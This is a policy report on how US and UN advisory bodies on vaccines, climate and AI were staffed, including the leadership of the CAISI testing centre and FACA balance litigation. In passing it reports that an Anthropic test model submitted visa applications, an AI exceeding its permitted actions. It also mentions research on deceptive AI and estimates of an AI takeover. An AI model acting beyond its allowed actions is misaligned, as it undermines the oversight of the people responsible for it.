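Under the proposal, judges would no longer have to classify people by viewpoint, but they would still have to decide which views are mainstream, which is much of what Silberman objected to. A committee that had already made up its mind could also easily meet the requirement by inviting one critic, recording an hour of polite discussion, and keeping its conclusions. And a court could step in only after there were discussions to review, when the advice might already have had its effect.

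### The vaccine committee

The most important recent case concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should get which vaccines. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members in about two days without the usual search and vetting, according to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) notes that the new members included some vocal vaccine sceptics. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in Massachusetts on 7 July 2025.

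On 6 January 2026 Judge Brian Murphy let the case go ahead. Fierce Pharma's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward* reported that he found it plausible the committee was unfairly tilted towards sceptics of COVID-19 and mRNA vaccines.

Murphy then asked both sides whether FACA applied at all. In his order in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, Murphy (2026) pointed to a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a similar health task force. The Supreme Court had said that the task force stopped being an advisory committee when Congress made its recommendations binding. If the same were true of the vaccine committee, the balance requirement would not have applied to it.

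On 16 March Murphy ruled preliminarily that the appointments had probably violated FACA, according to the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). He suspended 13 appointments, all the new committee's votes, and the childhood vaccine schedule the health department had issued in January, according to AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026).

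His finding on balance relied heavily on the members' expertise. The committee's charter requires them to know about immunisation practice, vaccine use or vaccine safety research, and he found that only about six of the 15 had meaningful expertise of this kind. A judge can compare a CV with a charter much more easily than he can decide how many vaccine sceptics a committee should have.

The government appealed to the First Circuit, and in June its lawyers asked for a fast decision. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the hearing on 6 October, Zorn told the judges that the committee couldn't meet, because Murphy might block any new members as well, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*.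 The judges also had doubts about Murphy's order. One said he couldn't tell what authority it was based on, Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported. That doubt seems to be about Murphy's power to suspend the appointments, so Murphy could be right that the committee was unbalanced and still have gone too far in correcting it.

### The climate group

A Massachusetts court also heard a case about the Energy Department's Climate Working Group. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers, all known for doubting mainstream assessments of climate change, to write a report in private on the effects of greenhouse gases. Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August, and Wright dissolved the group soon afterwards.

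The department argued that the researchers had only exchanged facts and information with officials, which FACA allows without a committee. Judge William Young disagreed and ruled in January 2026 that the department had violated the Act. The department had mostly argued that FACA didn't apply and did little to defend how the group was set up, so the case is more useful as a warning about the exemptions than as a guide to measuring balance.

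Massachusetts was a good place to bring both cases. It is in the First Circuit, where judges can review balance.

### An invented AI committee of 15

Suppose the Commerce Department creates a committee to advise on how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It appoints 15 people:

- six AI safety researchers from universities
- three AI safety researchers from non-profit institutes
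- four engineers from large AI companies
- two biosecurity specialists

Thirteen of them think AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. An association of AI start-ups thinks this fear is exaggerated and nominates a computer scientist who agrees. The department turns her down, and the association sues.

FACA applies because the members come from outside government and will make joint recommendations. The association can probably also show harm, since test requirements would affect its members and it asked to be represented. But if it sues in California, the government will cite the Ninth Circuit's trade decision and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

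If the case goes ahead, the committee has a strong case on functions, because all 15 members have relevant expertise, compared with about six of 15 on the vaccine committee. It would probably pass on points of view as well. A judge who followed Friedman or the Fifth Circuit would treat the committee's work as technical and accept a narrow range of members. A judge who followed Edwards would look at the members' employers and find a reasonable mix of universities, non-profits and companies. Under either approach, the court might never consider the members' thirteen-to-two split on catastrophic risk.

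The committee's politics would probably matter even less. If 14 of the 15 members voted for the same party, the association could point this out, but Edwards's approach gives little opportunity to ask members how they vote. Someone who thinks AI advice leans left will therefore struggle to prove it under FACA.

The same 15 people would be much harder to defend as fairly balanced if the department also asked them whether companies should need a licence to develop advanced models. That question is about costs, competition and who should hold power, as well as testing. Start-ups could go out of business, and the four company engineers all work for large firms that can afford a licence.

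The case would be even easier if the Commerce Secretary had announced that only people worried about catastrophe could apply. That would deliberately exclude a competing view, the sort of extreme case Bates had in mind.

Even then, the association shouldn't expect half the seats. A judge would probably tell the department to make a good-faith effort to add the missing perspective. In 1999 a court in Washington state found that committees on forest products had no environmental representatives, and it ordered the government to appoint at least one to each. One or two sceptics might be enough for the AI committee, and the department would still choose them.

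## Who has sat on US advisory bodies on AI, and how did that change with the administration?

People from business have held most of the outside seats on the main US advisory bodies on AI, under both President Biden and President Trump. Biden's bodies also included academics and civil rights leaders. Trump's science council had one academic and no civil rights leaders when the White House named its first members in March 2026, and Trump's AI task force consists almost entirely of officials.

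AI safety researchers from independent institutes have been absent throughout. The National AI Advisory Committee, the Homeland Security Department's AI board and the science council had 62 seats between them. Companies and a trade association held 38, and no institute that studies catastrophic AI risk held any.

The table sorts members by their main employer at the time of appointment. It counts the trade association as a company, and a union and several foundations as civil society. For the Energy Department's committee, it sorts only the three members whose AI experience was highlighted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026).

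| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Does FACA apply? | Members | Company | University | Civil society | Government | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | Law in 2021, first members in April 2022 | Act of Congress | Yes | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Safety and Security Board (Homeland Security) | April 2024 | Executive order and Homeland Security Act | No, the secretary exempted it | 22 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
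| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Relaunched January 2025, members named March 2026 | Executive order | Yes | 13, plus two co-chairs | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office of Science Advisory Committee (Energy) | Members named February 2026 | Department's own decision | Yes | 21 | At least 2 | – | – | At least 1, from a national laboratory | – |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | President's announcement and a charter | Probably not | At least 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

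### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in a law that took effect in January 2021. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs the committee. The department chose the first 27 members from people the public had nominated, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The vice chair came from Google, and other members came from Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic. Don Graves, then deputy commerce secretary, said such a diverse group would help the department weigh competition with China against the risks of AI.

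Members' employers are only a rough guide to their views, and the 13 members from industry did not all oppose regulation. Government Technology's *Who Serves on the New National AI Advisory Committee?* lists 12 members from individual companies, four of whom worked on ethics or privacy. Another two ran Parity and Credo AI, firms that help customers govern their AI or comply with rules on it, so stricter rules could have brought them business.

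People worried about catastrophic risk had more reason to complain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was probably the member closest to their field, and he worked for a company. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a one-paragraph statement issued that October, said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI", which is similar to the AI ethics camp's position. It added that these arguments should not crowd out AI's benefits either.

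The committee did, however, publish findings on AI's potential future risks that same month, and in December it made recommendations on setting up the US AI Safety Institute. In March 2024 it held a three-hour public briefing at which experts testified about the concept of "AI safety", according to NIST's (2024) announcement.

NAIAC spent more of its time on civil rights. Its archived page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), lists a working group on rights, trust and safety, and a ten-member subcommittee on law enforcement. The subcommittee included an assistant police chief from Miami, the head of AI at the data company Palantir, and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. Its membership was much broader than that of Attorney General Barr's policing commission. NAIAC called for agencies to publish summaries of how they use high-risk AI. It also wanted to narrow an exception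 that let them leave sensitive police uses out of their public inventories.

By May 2024 NAIAC had held 26 public sessions, heard from more than 70 experts and produced 18 sets of recommendations. NAIAC (2024) said Biden's AI order of October 2023 had put many of the committee's ideas into practice, including a chief AI officer in each agency, a White House AI council and easier immigration for AI experts. The timing is consistent with this claim, since the committee's first annual report came out five months before the order. However, the committee was assessing its own influence, and other people were proposing some of the same things. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

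On 28 January 2025 NAIAC approved ten priorities for the new Trump administration, according to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). They included a national AI literacy campaign, help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and legal authority and more money for the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025). That April Trump signed an order on AI education, which resembles the literacy proposal but could have come from many other sources. In June the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and its name no longer included "safety".

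The terms of the remaining 2022 members ended in April 2025. That left four people whom the department had added in September 2024 for three-year terms:

- Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the Office of Personnel Management
- Aneesh Chopra, chief strategy officer of the company Arcadia
- Angie Cooper, of the non-profit Heartland Forward
- Christopher Howard, of Arizona State University's enterprise arm

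In July 2026 NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings, and a list of current members was available by email request. The committee still accepts nominations, and its members may now have to advise on Trump's AI Action Plan. Congress required the committee, so the Commerce Department can't abolish it, but the department can leave it idle. It is hard to tell from the outside whether it has done so.

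### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, appointed an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and airlines. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum joined as users of the technology.

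Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) because of the "sensitive nature of the subject matter", according to DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). The Homeland Security Act allowed him to do so. The board's membership therefore didn't have to be fairly balanced, and a group that felt left out could not have sued under FACA.

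Several people felt that the board was missing someone. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security firm AppOmni, complained in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that it was full of companies selling closed models. He said they could recommend against open-source models "for 'safety reasons'" and profit from the result. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open models, had no seat, as Dayton Daily News noted. Asked about the membership, Mayorkas said it was very important to include the key developers of such a powerful technology.

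Whether that reply is good enough depends on what the board was for. A power company that wants to know how a chatbot might fail in a control room can sensibly ask the firm that built it. If the government asked the same firm whether to restrict open models, the firm would be judging its competitors. The board's official task was mostly to answer the first kind of question, but its subject was so broad that it could easily have started answering the second.

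The meaning of "AI" was also a problem. *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024) doubted that the board's members could agree on what they were guarding against. When Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, welcomed his appointment, he talked about turbulence prediction, which has little to do with the systems OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

This board had more members from civil rights groups than from universities. Maya Wiley and Damon Hewitt both led civil rights organisations, and Alexandra Reeve Givens ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital rights. Wiley argued that any board dealing with AI in infrastructure needed a civil rights perspective, because infrastructure affects whether people have equal access to information and services. Fei-Fei Li, a scientist at Stanford, was the only member from a university.

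In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, for keeping AI in infrastructure safe. It set out what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies should each do. The board had little time to urge them to follow it.

On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. The stated aim was to stop "the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership* listed the AI board among the affected committees and said members could reapply.

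This was part of a broader cut to advisory bodies rather than a verdict on the AI board in particular. The same memo removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating a Chinese hack of American telecoms companies, according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). The wider cuts affected more than 100 federal science committees, including one on long COVID, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026).

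### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has existed in roughly its current form since 2001, and each new president re-establishes it. Trump did so in January 2025 but took 14 months to name any members. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists the first 13, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

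John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the only academic. The figures for earlier councils in Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* show how unusual this is:

- Trump's first term: 7 academics out of 13 members, or 54%
- Biden: 19 out of 28, or 68%
- March 2026: 1 out of 13, or 8%

Trump can appoint 11 more members. Even if all 11 were academics, academics would hold 12 of the 24 seats, a smaller share than on either earlier council.

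The industry members have changed too, from mostly heads of research and chief technology officers under earlier presidents to chief executives and investors under Trump. By Taylor's count, only two of the seven industry members who served in Trump's first term were chief executives.

The companies represented have also changed since the Homeland Security board. Huang and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, sat on both. Meta had no seat on the earlier board but now has one through Zuckerberg, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were not among the 13. These companies have disagreed about open models and regulation, so it matters which of them have seats as well as how many seats industry has.

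Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the council had no biologists and said this left the country badly prepared for "an age of biotechnology". But Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su outstanding in both science and technology. Su and two other chief executives have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in engineering or physics.

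Sacks defended the White House's choice, calling the council's members some of the world's "most accomplished leaders in science and technology" and saying they would help America win in AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Names Tech Executives to PCAST to Shape Federal Tech Science Policy*. Kenny Evans, who studies science policy at Rice University, thought the list was about what one would expect, since presidents pick members who fit their priorities, which for Trump are AI, quantum computing and nuclear power.

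That defence works reasonably well for advice on how to build things faster, but less well for the report on AI risk that the new AI task force requested from the council in October 2026. The report must cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). None of the 13 council members named in March was a biologist or mainly an AI safety researcher.

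But the members don't have to write the report themselves. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, draft much of its text. Both groups could bring in the missing experts, although the council must still decide what to recommend.

In April 2024, Biden's council considered a report on how AI could speed up scientific research, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). The council's 19 academics may have helped with that work, but their presence didn't make catastrophic risk the subject.

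### The Energy Department's committee

The Energy Department supports much of America's basic research in physics and runs some of the country's most powerful computers. In 2025 it replaced six advisory committees, each for a different scientific field, with a single committee. It named the new committee's 21 members on 3 February 2026.

Bloomberg Law singled out three members for their AI experience: William Dally of Nvidia, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, and Michael Mahoney of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. All three are technical people, so this committee resembles the older science councils more than the 2026 one. The department said the committee would provide "independent advice on complex scientific and technical challenges" and that it showed the department's commitment to scientific integrity.

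Scientists' main complaint has been about the committee's size. Some told the American Institute of Physics' news service that the smaller committee might not be equipped to plan the future of the physical sciences. Its 21 members now have to cover fields that each used to have their own committee. Adding AI specialists leaves the other fields with less coverage, unless those specialists also know a field such as nuclear physics well. As of December 2026, ten months after the committee was created, its influence on AI policy was still unclear.

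### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced this task force on 4 October 2026 and named it the "Super Intelligence Force" after his preferred term for AI. Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks.

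FACA exempts groups made up entirely of regular federal staff. That exemption would probably cover the task force without Sacks, who left his White House job in March and may now be serving as a special government employee. The government could still argue that the task force exists to coordinate agencies rather than give advice.

One advantage of choosing officials is that they run agencies and can act on their conclusions. They can also consult whomever they like. Trump said they would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The list doesn't name universities or AI safety institutes, though the institutes might count as public interest groups.

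Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that safety, security and public trust would require collaboration with outside groups. The task force's other job is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), and this may also make people who worry about catastrophic risk uneasy.

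The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, where it did not discuss new laws or rules. It then had 120 days to produce its own report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. By early December 2026 it had not published the report or publicly named any outside advisers.

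It has started on one practical measure, a system for reporting AI incidents. Michael is now building it, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications and the leaders warned AI companies not to delay telling the government about such incidents. In November 2023, NAIAC had recommended better monitoring of AI risks through incident reports. Nothing suggests that Michael got the idea from NAIAC, and the many incidents in 2026 were reason enough to build the system.

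The task force has so far publicly sought technical advice only from the science council. It may also hear from CAISI, whose staff now report to the White House.

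## What happened when AI safety researchers were picked to lead the US testing centre?

Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and critics attacked him for his beliefs about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. He still held the post in July 2026, a year after the Trump administration had turned the institute into CAISI. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to direct CAISI in April 2026, but he lost the job in less than a week, according to press reports because of his ties to Anthropic, a former employer. FACA's balance requirement didn't apply to either post because both were staff jobs.

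### Christiano and the charge of speculation

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on alignment and studies whether AI systems are learning to manipulate or deceive people.

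The title of Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which reproduces an Ars Technica report, overstates his role. He was one of five people the Commerce Department named to the institute's leadership team. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to work on ways to reduce the risks.

The controversy was largely about an interview Christiano had given to the Bankless podcast in 2023. He put the chance of a deadly AI takeover at "something like" 10–20%, and the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at perhaps 50-50. The second figure seems to cover more than takeover, and it assumes that human-level AI arrives. Ars Technica introduced him with the 50-50 figure but left out that assumption.

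Critics called such numbers speculation. The institute was part of NIST, a measurement agency, and nobody can measure the probability of an AI takeover. A month before the appointment, VentureBeat had reported that NIST staff were "revolting" and that some had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared that the institute's objectivity would suffer because of Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which puts great weight on future generations. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources, which is weak evidence of a revolt.

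Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, defended the new team as "the best in their fields". This doesn't answer the critics, because an excellent researcher can still be biased. A better reply is that Paul Christiano's job didn't depend on his estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Those estimates are guesses, as are estimates near zero, but if he found that a model could break into a computer network, another laboratory could repeat the test. His beliefs could still affect which tests the institute ran first and how it described a borderline result, so outsiders need to see the tests and the methods.

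### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In May 2025 the Trump administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement left the institute's duties largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). By June the administration had dropped "safety" from the name. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute had tested companies' models only with their agreement.

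The testing work changed less than Lutnick implied. CAISI would still look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, which fits Christiano's 2024 job description. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

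The larger changes were to CAISI's other duties. It became the industry's main contact in government, and its tasks now included assessing rival countries' AI and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its tests also had to focus on "demonstrable risks", which probably leaves less room for the takeover scenarios Christiano had described.

By October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST page repeats the 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

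### Two accounts of Burns's removal

Mitchell (2026) reports the Commerce Department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department had picked Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but didn't explain why.

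In the other version, the White House removed Burns four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Stanciuc also blames Burns's tie to Anthropic, but notes that the government never gave a detailed explanation.

The two versions differ on whether Burns had really started the job, but the causes they give could both be true, since a White House objection may be why the department changed direction.

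The timing supports the press reports. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". But the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time, so the government was apparently willing to rely on the company's model but not to let a former Anthropic researcher run the testing centre.

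There were also good reasons to hesitate over Burns. CAISI tests Anthropic's unreleased models, and a director from the company might go easy on former colleagues or still own shares in it. Officials with such conflicts usually sell their shares and stay out of certain decisions, but a director who stayed out of everything involving Anthropic would have missed a large part of the centre's work.

### Fall's three months

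Fall, a science administrator, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a technology research non-profit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

Fall had little influence over the biggest AI decision of his tenure, the June export controls on two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline, and he held technical meetings with the company. But by Transformer's account, the outcome depended on people closer to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Transformer is arguing for a stronger CAISI. Transformer's main funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety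 work.

Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In its April statement to reporters, the department had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. But his superior at NIST had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace him, so the department was expecting a vacancy.

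In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House forced Fall out as well, and asks why. Most coverage describes Fall's departure as an ordinary resignation, and the department has given no other reason for it.

### The halt to public reports

Fall was still director when CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June 2026, says the pause would last while the government carried out that month's executive order on advanced models. The officials behind the pause, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue its testing in private.

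Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. But CAISI could leave out those details and still publish its main findings. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argues that the reports help other researchers and deter businesses from using unsafe Chinese models.

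CAISI still published some assessments of Chinese models despite the halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, rated that model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed the same month and covered a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had called for them.

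CAISI also still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft advice about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model.

Both July reports were about Chinese models, so they give outsiders little help in checking whether CAISI is too harsh or too lenient with American companies. People worried about its staff's beliefs or former employers would most want to know that.

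### Who leads CAISI now

Officially, the acting director is Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. He became director of NIST on 30 June 2026, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), and took on CAISI three weeks later. The Commerce Department said in July it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November, 16 weeks after Fall resigned, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

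Cairncross and Kratsios, one of whom was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing, also have a large say in running the centre. Lutnick invited them in about April to co-manage it, and in October the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to them, according to Reuters, citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

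According to the Associated Press, some critics of the arrangement worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its regular budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

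In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The Foundation's announcement describes him as a current senior tech adviser at CAISI, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) refers to his government job in the past tense. A footnote in the announcement says that in his work at CAISI he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. He therefore kept a government role, but a much narrower one, since testing models had been the core of his job in 2024.

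It makes sense for him to stay out of testing any company's models, because an OpenAI board member who tested a rival's model could learn its secrets or delay its release. It is less clear what he should do about general guidance, such as the draft on uplift, which would affect OpenAI along with everyone else.

Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company and joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

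He still warned that people could soon lose control of AI catastrophically and permanently, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to make this risk acceptably small. The foundation cited his concern about catastrophic risk as a reason to appoint him, though his critics had treated it in 2024 as a reason to keep him out of a government testing job.

### Beliefs, employers and politics

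Critics objected to the two researchers because of their beliefs about risk, their former employers and their political associations, and often treated these as a single objection.

Christiano's beliefs are well documented because he stated them himself, but there is much less evidence that they distorted CAISI's work. The GLM-5.2 assessment, which came out while he was probably still head of AI safety, is not alarmist. It found that the model would help with some cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but also that it might be harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese models of its type. According to *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Neither example proves that the centre is unbiased, and the second is a company's account of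 its own test results.

According to press reports, Burns's ties to Anthropic were the reason for what happened to him. Beliefs about risk don't seem to explain it, since Christiano would have been an obvious person to remove if the administration had wanted to rid CAISI of people who worry about catastrophe.

There is better evidence that the objection was to Burns's former employer, Anthropic, although it consists of press reports and timing. The objection looks more like hostility to Anthropic than a general concern about conflicts of interest. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and CAISI tests both companies' models, but the reports mention only Anthropic as a problem. Christiano then kept a role at CAISI while sitting on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a closer tie than a past job. The cases differ, though, because Burns would have run the whole centre and Christiano had agreed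 to stay out of evaluations.

The evidence about politics is the weakest. Christiano's critics pointed to effective altruism, a movement rather than a party, and the reports don't discuss how either man votes. Fall's service in Trump's first administration may have made him a safer choice than Burns, but he had also run a large science office. If the White House mainly objected to Anthropic as an opponent, it might have accepted a researcher who was just as worried about AI but had worked elsewhere.

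## How were the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI chosen?

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the UN General Assembly appointed everyone on his list in a single vote. At most three of the 40 work mainly on AI safety, and four work for large US technology companies. When the panel published its first report in July 2026, critics still complained that it gave catastrophic risk too much prominence. They also complained, with more evidence, that outsiders couldn't check the members' interests.

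### The advisory body that proposed the panel

In 2023 Guterres convened a temporary High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members advised him on policy. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a permanent scientific panel and a regular meeting at which every government could discuss AI. In September 2024 UN member states agreed to create both, and in August 2025 they settled the details in resolution 79/325. The yearly meeting is now called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

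Under the new arrangement, the panel assesses evidence, and governments discuss what to do about it at the Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that making recommendations would quickly politicise the panel, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

### How far governments should steer the choice

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) commented on an early draft of the resolution, which proposed separate Expert and Advisory Committees and had the Secretary-General appoint the Expert Committee's two chairs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a university research group, suggested letting an advisory council review the annual report, to balance "scientific independence with political legitimacy". Negotiators dropped the two committees and settled on one panel that elects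 its own chairs.

They disagreed most about how much influence governments should have. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that his side wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some role in guiding how the panel ran. Richer countries fiercely opposed any government influence. In an open competition, a lecturer in a small country is up against professors at Stanford and Cambridge, and a government nomination could help her get noticed. But a government can also use its nomination to reward someone loyal.

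The compromise was an open call for candidates, with "due consideration to nominations from Member States". Guterres had to consider governments' nominees but didn't have to choose any. At least one got a seat, an expert nominated by Russia, to whom Ukraine later objected.

The negotiators agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, and they tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, but the draft of 17 July required it. The final text requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so if appointed. It doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures. It also encourages governments and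 other donors to support the panel through publicly disclosed contributions.

Governments couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so they left the panel to write its own, but they kept some control over it. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, which is why the panel's report leaves out autonomous weapons. It also allows the UN General Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms during a review in 2027, well before the members finish their three years on the panel.

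### From 2,600 candidates to one list

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew candidates from more than 140 countries. In Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, he credits three UN bodies with an "independent review" of them:

- the International Telecommunication Union
- UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency
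- the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies

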